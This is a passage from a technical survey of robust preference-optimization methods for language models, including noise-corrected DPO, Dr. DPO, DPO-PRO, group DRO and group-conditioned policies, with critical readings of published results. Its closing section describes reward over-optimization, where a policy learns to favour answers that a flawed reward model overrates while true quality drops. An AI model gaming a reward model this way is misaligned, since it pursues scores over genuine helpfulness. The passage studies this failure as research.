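$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} \;=\; \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

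The form on the left, averaged over random label flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct label. The form on the right shows that every pair, including the mislabeled ones, gets a constant added push toward the answer recorded as preferred.

In the four-pair batch, the slopes of the ordinary loss on the three correct pairs sum to 0.96, and the slope on the mislabeled pair is 0.86. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the correction adds 0.5 to each slope, for totals of 2.46 and 1.36. If all four pairs affect the same behavior, the net push in the right direction grows from 0.10 to 1.10. It grows because correct labels outnumber the wrong one, even though the loss has no way to tell which label is wrong.

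The correction only works when what the model learns from one pair carries over to others. A model flexible enough to memorize each pair separately can lower the corrected loss without limit by fitting every label, right or wrong, because the loss gradient doesn't shrink to zero as the fit improves. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming bounded parameters. Their error bounds also imply that the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped. This factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at a rate of 40%.

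Conservative DPO, an earlier heuristic, smooths the labels instead. Its loss is $\ell(m) + \varepsilon m$, so it weakens the push on every pair. The next table compares these losses on two calculated quantities. The first is the mislabeled pair's share of the total push in the batch, assuming all pairs' margins are equally sensitive to the parameters. The second is the probability that a flexible model with unlimited data would learn for a comparison on which people split 75 to 25.

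| Method | Setting | Mislabeled pair's share of the push | Learned probability at a 75–25 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL DPO | $\gamma = 1$ | 81% | 0.63 |
| Conservative DPO | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 54% | 0.70 |
| Plain DPO | none | 47% | 0.75 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 43% | 0.81 |
| Dr. DPO | $\beta' = 2$ | 29% | 0.90 |
| Dr. DPO | $\beta' = 1$ | 16% | 1.00 |

The methods that give the least weight to the mislabeled pair assign the highest probability to the majority's choice. That is right if the 25% are mistakes, but in the earlier two-group example the same 75–25 split came from real differences in taste. In that example, Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 2$ would raise group B's loss from 1.06 under ERM to 1.64, while group DRO lowered it to 0.69.

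### Results with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews from preferences with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward. After 1,000 steps, noise-corrected DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as plain DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, plain DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The test suits the correction well because the errors were random and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner.

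An assumed error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ worked best of the four values tried on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, whose true error rate is unknown. With Llama-2-7B, noise-corrected DPO improved the starting model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

Wu and colleagues tested all of these methods on the same comparisons with Pythia-2.8B. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ordered correctly.

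| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Noise-corrected DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO scored highest at every noise level, even when the researchers flipped no labels. They attribute the gain on unflipped data to mistakes already in the dataset, which is plausible. The choice of measure may also have helped, because maximizing the average probability of the recorded choice is closer to maximizing accuracy than minimizing the logistic loss is. Dr. DPO could therefore score higher on this measure even if no labels were wrong.

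Dr. DPO's effect on the quality of generated answers is less certain. GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's preferred ones 56.7% of the time after training on the original labels and 61.7% after training with 40% of the labels flipped. Corrupting the data shouldn't improve a model, so differences of about 5 points may be noise. With 40% flipped, Dr. DPO had a larger lead of 12.7 points over plain DPO. It didn't get this lead by moving further from the reference model, since its KL divergence from that model was slightly smaller (7.96 versus 8.32).

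### An ambiguity set around each preference

A developer can keep the prompts and answers fixed and let the adversary change only the preference between the answers, rather than reweight pairs. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DPO-PRO. The method starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first answer, which can come from repeated votes, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model. The adversary may choose any probability $p$ in the chi-squared set defined by $(p-q)^2 \le \rho\, q(1-q)$.

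The expected loss is linear in $p$, so the worst case is always at one end of the allowed interval:

$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The sign is negative when the model favors the first answer and positive when it favors the second, so the adversary always contradicts the model. Computing this costs almost nothing.

The best response is to learn a probability closer to one half than $q$. At $\rho = 0.1$, a flexible model would learn 0.88 for a 95–5 split, 0.61 for a 75–25 split, and exactly 0.5 for any $q$ between 0.35 and 0.65. In this setting, KL DPO shrinks all score gaps by the same factor, whereas DPO-PRO removes the gaps for close calls and preserves more of the gaps for clear preferences. Most preference datasets have a single vote per pair, so $q$ is 0 or 1, the interval has no width, and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO. Smoothing the labels restores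 some width but gives every pair the same interval, so it can't separate doubtful labels from reliable ones.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of preference data. They took preference probabilities from a reward model and mixed in a share $\alpha$ of the reversed preference. The table gives win rates, in percent, against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

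| Reversed share | Plain DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.03$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.2 | 41.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.3 | 36.2 | 38.8 | 35.2 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| 0.6 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO beat plain DPO only at a reversed share of 0.6, where the training preferences point the wrong way. An answer that everyone prefers then has $q = 0.4$, and every $q$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At $\rho = 0.1$, DPO-PRO ignores that whole range, so its ideal policy is the starting model. Its advantage may therefore come from learning less, which could be tested by comparing its win rate with the starting model's. Dr. DPO, by contrast, was best at 0.3, where most of the signal is still right, and worst at 0.6, as expected from a method that amplifies the majority preference.

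With the reward model as judge, the smallest radius beat plain DPO on clean preferences, 32.6% to 29.8%, so a very small set does not necessarily hurt performance when labels are correct. The results were much worse on a second task, in which Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to write reward functions that decide which women in a maternal health program receive phone calls. With clean labels, plain DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% of the labels reversed, DPO-PRO led with 63.9%, followed by Dr. DPO with 54.8% and plain DPO with 45.0%. DPO-PRO did 29 points better with corrupted labels than with clean ones, which is hard to explain except by a noisy evaluation. The dataset has only 190 distinct prompts, so neither DPO-PRO's 20-point loss to plain DPO on clean labels nor its 19-point gain on corrupted ones is reliable.

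### Uncertain rankings

Some datasets rank several answers instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to such lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best answer, then of the best remaining one, and so on. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, place a total variation set around each observed ranking. The loss becomes

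$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho \max_{\text{rankings}} \ell.$$

The worst ranking for the model is the reverse of its own, so the adversary can find it by sorting the scores. It doesn't need to search every possible ranking, of which there are 24 for four answers and over 3 million for ten.

With two answers, this loss acts like conservative DPO on pairs that the model orders as the label does. On pairs that the model orders the other way, the label is already the worst case, so the loss is the same as in plain DPO. The method therefore limits overconfidence but does not discount suspicious labels. When the model orders a pair correctly, a wrong label keeps its full influence on training, while a correct label loses some.

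The researchers trained on UltraFeedback, which has four ranked answers per prompt. They corrupted the rankings by either swapping the two adjacent answers with the closest ratings or moving a lower-ranked answer to the top. For Qwen3-8B, the table gives Kendall's $\tau$ on clean test rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Training rankings | Ordinary listwise | Robust, $\rho = 0.05$ | Robust, $\rho = 0.10$ |
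|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-ties swapped in 40% | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-ties swapped in all | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong answer on top in 40% | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong answer on top in all | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

At a radius of 0.05, the robust loss lowered performance by 0.015 with clean labels. It gained more than that only under the most severe corruption, a wrong answer at the top of every list, and even then the model remained far below its clean-label performance. At a radius of 0.10, the robust loss did worse than the ordinary one in every row. Qwen3-0.6B showed much the same pattern. The test also included the pairwise methods from the previous section. With a wrong answer at the top of every list, plain DPO scored 0.039 on the larger model, KL DPO −0.016 and total variation DPO −0.056, as one would expect if worst-case weights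 amplify wrong labels.

In an online version, the policy writes the answers and a reward model ranks them. With four answers per prompt and GPT-4 as the judge, raising the radius from 0 to 0.05 increased Qwen3-8B's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 23.8% to 28.9%. The reward-model win rates in the same experiment are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 prompts. If so, each win rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the 5-point gain is uncertain.

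### Preferences without a single score

Bradley–Terry scores can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores and instead looks for a policy that, apart from a KL penalty, no competitor beats more than half the time. A narrow majority can decide which policy this is. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets an adversary choose both the competitor and the preference probabilities, with a KL budget $\rho$ shared across all pairs of answers. Moving a 52–48 preference to an even split takes a KL divergence of about 0.0008, while moving a 75–25 preference takes 0.14, so the adversary uses the least of its budget when it reverses narrow majorities.

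The first test used 60 artificial games with three answers each, one narrow majority and two wide ones. When the training and test budgets matched, the robust policy had a better worst-case value than the ordinary Nash policy in all 60 games. The gains were 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. But when the preferences could change by only 0.05, a policy trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse than the ordinary one in every game, because it was trained for far more uncertainty than there was.

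In a larger test, the researchers simulated three groups of annotators, who prefer detailed, concise or balanced answers, and varied the mix. The robust policy won under at least 77% of the sampled mixes at every combination of budgets. It did best with the smallest training budget, winning under 98.6% of mixes close to the original. It is hard to judge the size of the benefit from these figures, because the measure counts a mix as a win whenever the robust policy gets at least half the votes, including ties. Near the original mix, an exact Nash policy can lose only narrowly unless its rival moves further from the reference model.

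The summarization results are easier to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5B with robust and ordinary Nash training and compared the results on 1,000 prompts, using three language models not used in training as judges. The robust model won five of six comparisons, with 58% to 73% of the votes, and tied the sixth with 49%. With 1,000 prompts, wins of this size are not due to chance. However, the robust algorithm also uses a separately trained opponent, while the ordinary method uses a mixture of the current and reference models. Running the robust algorithm with the preferences held fixed would show how much of the gain comes from robustness.

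### Telling noise from a neglected minority

A developer can find out what the high-loss pairs contain by having people relabel some of them. The losses should come from a model that was not trained on those pairs, since a model that has memorized a wrong label gives it a low loss.

If 90% of annotators belong to the majority, a new panel asked to relabel a pair will reject a minority member's honest choice about as firmly as a misclick. It is better to return the pair to the original annotator, or to someone from the same group, without showing the earlier answer, because people usually repeat a real preference but rarely repeat an accident.

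Suppose annotators slip on 5% of labels, and a developer returns 200 high-loss pairs to the people who labeled them. If all the original labels were slips, about 5% of the choices would come out the same again. If all were real preferences, about 95% would. A result of 40% implies that real preferences make up

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} \approx 39\%$$

of the sample, give or take about 8 percentage points. Here, Dr. DPO or heavy trimming would suppress many honest choices, and KL DPO would amplify even more mistakes.

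Developers can also use the repeated labels to choose a remedy. If annotators change most of their choices and a fresh panel agrees on the new answer, correcting or dropping those labels is the most direct remedy, and Dr. DPO or the noise-corrected loss can help when there are too many errors to check. If most choices stay the same and the disagreement is between groups, the developer should give the model information about the group or consider group DRO. If annotators contradict themselves and the panel is also split, the pair is a close call, and several votes on it would provide the probability that DPO-PRO needs.

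Wrong labels are concentrated in the high-loss sample, so it should not be used to estimate the flip rate $\varepsilon$. A random sample of the same size, relabeled in the same way, gives a much better estimate.

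## Training for the worst-served group of people or tasks

If relabeling shows that a model's high-loss pairs come from people with different preferences, a developer can train for those people directly with group DRO. A group may be a country, a profession or a type of task. Whether this helps depends on how the developer decides which group is worst served and on whether the model has information about who it is answering.

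### One preference loss per group

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) writes the user's group into the prompt and applies group DRO to each group's DPO loss. Training alternates between updating the group weights and updating the model.

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset. Suppose it has a loss of $\ell$ and comes from group $g$, which supplies $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons.

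2. Multiply the group's weight $w_g$ by $e^{\eta N \ell / N_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to one.

3. Take a gradient step on the comparison, with the gradient multiplied by $w_g N / N_g$.

A group with 1% of the data comes up in 1% of the draws, but the factor $N/N_g$ makes each of its updates 100 times as large. The weights therefore respond to a group's average loss, not its size. The large updates also make training noisier. For policies whose answer scores are linear in the parameters, the error bound after $T$ steps is proportional to $\sqrt{N/(N_{\min} T)}$, where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group.

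Because the prompt names the group, the model can answer each group differently. Ramesh and colleagues prove that it then makes no difference whether the policy maximizes the average KL-regularized reward or the lowest group's. The policy's answers to one group don't limit its answers to another, so a policy that is best for each group separately maximizes both objectives. The robust loss can therefore help only when data, model capacity or training time is limited.

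The simulations compare the robust method with importance weighting, which weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. They used two groups, 300 comparisons and 20 random seeds. When the groups differed only in size, the robust method was slightly better, except in one case where the two tied. In the main design, one group's comparisons were also harder to learn, and the robust method was clearly better. In a variant of that design, the robust version with a squared loss had a lower worst-group loss than importance weighting but chose worse actions. The robust version with the DPO loss chose the best actions.

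The test on real opinions uses GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each training comparison marked a country's most popular answer as preferred over another answer chosen at random. They used a squared loss called IPO (identity preference optimization), which moves the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target instead of increasing it without limit. Over five seeds, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy than plain IPO on the worst-served country, and its losses differed less between countries.

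The survey experiment has no importance-weighted baseline. Importance weighting might not have helped much, because the worst groups were not the smallest. If the groups are numbered in the order the countries are listed, the two worst were Egypt and Japan, and Japan has the most data. Equal weighting would have lowered Japan's share from 28% to 20%.

The comparison with plain IPO also has weaknesses. For IPO, the developers reduced the learning rate when the average validation loss stopped improving. For the robust version, they reduced it when the worst group's loss stopped improving, which gives that version an advantage on worst-group measures. The test sets are small, too. A tenth of the Egyptian data is 57 examples, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of almost 6 points on any one split. A 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same label, so the model learns each country's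 most common answer and nothing about how many people disagree with it.

### When nobody has labeled the groups

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, infers groups of annotators from the preference data. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each reward model to its annotators, and repeats. Ramesh and colleagues describe the last stage as training the policy to maximize the lowest reward across the groups.

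The inference needs several comparisons from the same person. In the earlier two-group example, 90% of people choose the short answer with probability 0.8 and 10% choose it with probability 0.3. Suppose the developer knows these two probabilities and assigns each person to the group that makes their choices more likely. With one comparison per person, 72% of the people assigned to the minority belong to the majority. This falls to 38% with five comparisons and 24% with ten. A policy trained for the inferred minority would therefore partly serve the majority.

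A second problem is that rewards are hard to compare across groups. A Bradley–Terry model fits only the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores does not change the model's predictions. But it can change which group has the lowest reward, and so which group the policy is trained for. A developer can set a common zero point by measuring each group's gain over the reference model. The scale remains uncertain, because people who choose more consistently produce larger score gaps even if they do not care more about the outcome.

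### Why a divided group can take all the weight

Losses have a fixed zero point, but they are also misleading, because a group's loss depends both on how well the model serves it and on how much its members agree. For a model that knows only which group a person belongs to, the lowest possible average loss on a comparison is 0.20 if the group splits 95 to 5 and 0.67 if it splits 60 to 40. Careless labeling also raises this minimum. Group DRO uses the raw loss, so it can treat a divided group as a badly served one.

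Suppose that group C splits 95 to 5, group D splits 60 to 40, and the model knows which group it is answering. Once the model has learned D's preferences perfectly, D's loss stays at 0.67. C's loss is above 0.67 only if the model gives less than about 51% probability to the answer that 95% of C prefers. Once that probability passes 51%, the adversary moves all its weight to D, where the model has nothing left to learn, and the model stops improving on C.

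The correction is to subtract each group's best attainable loss, $L_g^*$:

$$\min_\theta \max_w \sum_g w_g \big[L_g(\theta) - L_g^*\big], \qquad L_g^* = \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta').$$

The difference in brackets is called the excess loss. The next table shows its effect when groups C and D are the same size and the model must make one prediction for both. In this example, 95% of C and 40% of D prefer the short answer.

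| Objective | Predicted probability of the short answer | Excess loss for C | Excess loss for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Group DRO on raw loss | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Group DRO on excess loss | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Raw-loss DRO serves D almost perfectly and gives C no useful prediction. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) make the same criticism of Group Robust Preference Optimization in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. That method limits the largest group loss, but a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from its own optimum.

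*AutoMixAlign* (2025) applies the correction to groups that are tasks. It first trains a specialist model on each task's data and uses the specialist's loss as an estimate of $L_g^*$. It then trains one model on all tasks, giving more weight to the tasks with the largest excess loss. One version multiplies each task's loss by its weight, and the other draws more data from tasks with larger weights. The specialists together process the dataset about once, so the procedure takes about as much compute as two DPO runs.

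The correction is accurate only if each specialist's loss is close to $L_g^*$, the lowest achievable loss on its task. If a specialist memorizes its training data, its training loss is near zero, and subtracting it leaves the raw loss almost unchanged. If a specialist has too little data to learn the task, its held-out loss is high, so the model being trained appears close to the best achievable loss when it could still improve a lot. A developer should therefore estimate $L_g^*$ on held-out comparisons and treat the estimate for a small group as an upper limit.

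In *STaR-DRO*, standard group DRO lowered a measure of labeling accuracy on clinical messages by 1.9 points on average for the three smaller Llama models. The paper's method avoids this drop by adding weight only to groups that remain hard over many batches. But a group with a high irreducible loss also remains hard, so a method that relies only on smoothing losses over time would still give it extra weight.

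### Difficulty bins in reasoning training

Groups can also be sets of problems that are currently equally hard for the model. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply group DRO to GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and rewards each answer relative to the others. They sort problems into bins by how often the model solves each one in at least one of eight attempts. Problems change bins as the model improves.

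They tested two independent methods. The first raises the weight of bins with a high average loss. The second keeps all problems equally likely but gives some bins more attempts per problem, while keeping the overall average at four. In their analysis, the number of attempts that minimizes gradient noise is proportional to the square root of a bin's variance. If two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, their problems should get two and six attempts, respectively.

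They trained Qwen3 base models on 14,100 math problems. The table gives pass@8, the percentage of test problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Model size | GRPO | Reweighted bins | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The largest gain is 7.4 percentage points (13.13% relative), on the 4-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from the run's highest-scoring checkpoint, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate more. But both methods improved all three models by at least 4.9 points, so adaptive training very probably helps here.

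It is less clear that the gain comes from focusing on the worst group. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a problem's answers from each answer's reward, so the relative rewards sum to zero. Under the published formula, a bin's loss at the start of an update therefore contains only the KL penalty, however hard its problems are. The weights may partly measure how far the policy has moved on a bin. They also don't sum to one, so they can increase the overall step size. A GRPO run with a retuned learning rate would show how much the step size contributes to the gain.

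If all attempts at a problem fail, the relative rewards are all zero, and multiplying them by a larger weight changes nothing. Impossible problems therefore cannot dominate training as a divided group can, which may be why raw loss causes less trouble here. In a separate test on MATH, a collection of competition problems, the worst group's first-attempt solve rate was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with ordinary group DRO and 39.6% with the smoothed weights.

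### Shifts inside the groups

All of these methods assume that each group stays as it was in training. Jian and Yang's method, TPO, also lets the adversary change the data within a group. The adversary may change the mix of groups within a total variation limit, move the prompt's embedding by a few gradient steps, and reverse up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels. Reversing labels turns the DPO loss $\ell(m)$ at margin $m$ into $\ell(m) + \rho \max(m, 0)$, which equals the listwise loss of the previous section when there are two answers. This loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or about 2.9 when $\rho = 0.05$, so training does not push the margin any higher.

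They tested each component separately on emotion-labeled text, which a clustering algorithm had divided into six groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Method | No shift | Group mix | Prompts | Preferences | All three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Group component only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
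| Preference component only | 78.3 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| Prompt component only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| All three components | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

The group component, which amounts to Group Robust Preference Optimization, did little even when only the mix of groups changed. Most of the benefit came from perturbing the prompts, which helped most when there was no shift. This suggests that the perturbations act more as regularization than as protection against particular shifts. With Llama-3.2-1B, the group component also made almost no difference, changing worst-group accuracy under a group shift from 83.44% to 83.39%.

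Jian and Yang's general benchmarks also give some support to the earlier suspicion that KL DPO's largest gains came from over-trained baselines. After one epoch of plain DPO on answers rated by the same reward model, their Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.5% in mathematics and 75.4% in instruction following. Xu and colleagues' KL DPO models had similar scores, while Xu and colleagues' plain DPO baseline scored far lower. The training setups differ, but plain DPO can evidently achieve most of that gain.

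### An adversary that chooses the preferences

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train for the worst case over trade-offs between objectives. Their policy receives the desired trade-off in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The adversary draws trade-offs from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over proportions, and has the policy answer a small batch of prompts. It then shifts the distribution toward the trade-offs that produced the lowest weighted reward. The policy trains with PPO on trade-offs from the new distribution, and the two steps repeat. Limits on the distribution's parameters keep it spread out, so training cannot concentrate entirely on a single extreme trade-off.

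Rewards for different objectives have different scales, so comparing them creates the same problem as comparing rewards across groups. Lee and colleagues therefore give the adversary each answer's approximate rank within the batch instead of its raw reward.

Researchers trained Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful prompts. Their method had a weighted reward of 0.76 at the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness that it served worst, while the best of four alternatives had 0.41 at its own worst trade-off. For humor and helpfulness, the figures were 1.08 and 0.67. On summarization, their method did worse than the best alternative, scoring −0.28 against −0.18. The two summarization objectives barely conflict, so an adversary searching for badly served trade-offs has little to find.

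Replacing the adversary with a fixed distribution of trade-offs tests its effect better than comparing the method with the alternatives, which differ from the method in many ways. On a second collection of prompts, the adversary did only modestly better than the best of three fixed distributions for harmlessness and helpfulness, but much better for humor and helpfulness. The fixed distribution that worked best for the first pair worked worst for the second, so an adversary at least saves the developer from searching for a new distribution for every pair of objectives.

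Lee and colleagues also prove a short lemma about what an average leaves out. Suppose a small region of preferences has probability $\varepsilon$. One policy earns $u$ outside the region and $v \le u$ inside it. Another earns $u + \Delta$ outside and $v - \Delta$ inside. The second policy's advantage on average is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\Delta - \varepsilon\Delta = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\Delta,$$

while its lowest reward is worse by $\Delta$. An average objective therefore prefers the second policy whenever the region has a probability below one half, and a worst-case objective always prefers the first. The regions here are sets of trade-offs, but the algebra is the same for groups of people. It also gives the price of the worst-case choice. If the region has a probability of 1%, protecting it gives up an average gain of $0.98\Delta$.

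### The dispute over the worst-off group

Both supporters and opponents of maximin, the rule of maximizing the worst-off group's outcome, can cite this lemma. Supporters argue that the worst-off group has a claim that is not reflected in an average. Under ERM, a group's influence may reflect only how easy its members were to recruit. A trivial gain for many people can also hide a serious loss to a few in the average, as when the admissions assistant in the earlier example stops mentioning financial aid.

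Opponents reply that maximin lets a tiny group veto large gains for everyone else. If that group is already the worst off, no benefit to others can justify the slightest cost to it. The rule also depends heavily on how a developer divides people into groups. Dividing a group in two can only lower the minimum, and in small groups the apparent minimum is often sampling noise. Ramesh and colleagues accept part of this objection. They warn that their objective may be too conservative and propose minimizing

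$$(1-\chi) \times \text{average loss} + \chi \times \text{worst-group loss}.$$

In their simulations, raising $\chi$ from 0 to 1 lowered the worst group's loss and raised the average.

This example shows how wide the range between the extremes is. Suppose the worst-off group contains 1% of users, and we measure two changes to a model by their effect on how well people are served.

| Change | Effect on the 99% | Effect on the worst-off 1% | Average effect |
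|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.10 | −0.01 | +0.099 |
| Second | +0.01 | −0.50 | +0.005 |

Maximizing the average would accept both changes, while maximin would reject both. Most people would probably accept the first and reject the second, and any $\chi$ between about 0.01 and 0.91 gives that result, so a developer doesn't need an exact value to avoid the worst mistakes of both rules. Developers could also maximize average welfare subject to a minimum for each protected group, as in a 2026 method by Latham and Moharrami that Brodkey and colleagues describe.

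The case for pure maximin is weakest when groups are small, their losses are noisy, and those losses still include the irreducible part. The adversary may then upweight a group that the model already serves as well as it can, which makes the model worse for everyone else.

### Telling the policy which group it serves

Much of the dispute disappears if the model can give different groups different answers. Brodkey and colleagues study this case for a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. A policy assigns each user a lottery over the answers, based on which groups the user belongs to. They measure how well the policy serves a group by its distortion, which is the average utility the group would get from its best single lottery divided by the average utility it gets from the policy. A distortion of 1 means the policy does as well as the best single lottery, and lower is better.

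When groups don't overlap, a developer can train a separate lottery for each. But a user may be a parent, a beginner and over 60 at once, and training separately for every combination of $K$ groups requires up to $2^K$ lotteries. The researchers' algorithm instead keeps one lottery and one weight per group. It gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries, observes one choice between two answers, and updates all of those groups. The final policy averages the policies from every round.

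They prove that, with enough data, every group's distortion is at most

$$\frac{b}{2} \cdot \frac{e^b + 1}{e^b - 1},$$

where $b$ measures how reliably people choose the answer with the higher utility. The bound is 1.08 at $b = 1$ and about 2.1 at $b = 4$. It gets worse as choices become more reliable because perfectly reliable choices reveal only which answer people prefer and not by how much. No method can improve on the bound if group membership is unrelated to preferences. If almost all members of a group share a favorite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

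The main experiment uses 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The algorithms received one simulated choice per person, and the researchers used held-out ratings to measure utility. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas. The table gives the average distortion for the worst group.

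| Policy | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one lottery for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all answers equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee experiment, a distortion of 1.28 means the worst group received about 78% of the utility it could have had, while the conditioned policy gave it about 93%. The 95% interval for the reduction in distortion is 0.15 to 0.25. Both policies that gave everyone the same lottery left the worst group worse off than no training did, because they moved toward the majority's favorites.

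The evidence for language models is more limited. Each experiment has one prompt and at most six answers, and the researchers chose some groups because their preferences differed from the average, which makes conditioning more useful. The theory does not guarantee these results either. At the size of the coffee experiment, the 95% bound on how strongly the whole population might prefer another lottery is about 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. The bound is looser for smaller groups, since a group with 1% of users needs 100 times as many comparisons in total to reach the same precision.

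Brodkey and colleagues also did not test a group-robust objective. Their experiments show that telling the policy about groups helps. The opinion survey tests the robust loss on a policy that already has this information, since the prompt included the country for both methods. The evidence for telling the policy about groups is stronger than the evidence for the robust loss, so a developer who knows users' groups should first add them to the input and then check whether group DRO improves on ordinary training.

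### What each method needs to know

| Method | Information for training | Information about the user at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | A group label for every comparison | The user's group |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Several comparisons from each annotator, linked to that person | None |
| AutoMixAlign | The task of each comparison | None |
| TPO | Group labels or clusters, and limits for three kinds of shift | None |
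| Adversarial preferences | A reward model for each objective | The trade-off the user wants |
| Difficulty bins | Problems with checkable answers | None |
| Group-conditioned lotteries | All group memberships of each annotator | All group memberships of the user |

Methods that use information about the user at deployment can misjudge that user. In the earlier two-group example, suppose a model trained on correct labels sometimes mistakes minority members for majority members. If it does this for more than about 14% of the minority, the minority's average loss is higher than under group DRO's neutral prediction. Asking users what they want is safer than guessing from their background, and a model should have a default policy for users who would rather not say.

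## Optimizing a policy against a learned reward

Reward models and ordinary DPO learn from a fixed set of answers. In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the policy generates new answers and the reward model scores them. Training moves the policy toward the highest-scoring answers, some of which score high only because the reward model is wrong. Changing the policy therefore shifts the distribution of answers, even if users and their questions stay the same.

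Optimizing a policy against a learned reward often leads to over-optimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) traces the standard demonstration to a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The learned reward climbed steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's score peaked and then fell.

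For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9.99% and a bad one 0.01%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model is right about the first two but gives the bad answer a reward of 2. The table shows the best policy for the learned reward at several values of the KL penalty $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Ordinary answer | Good answer | Bad answer | Learned reward | True reward |
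|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 44.9% | 0.3% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 13.5% | 82.0% | 4.5% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 5.0% | 82.7% | 12.3% | 1.07 | 0.70 |
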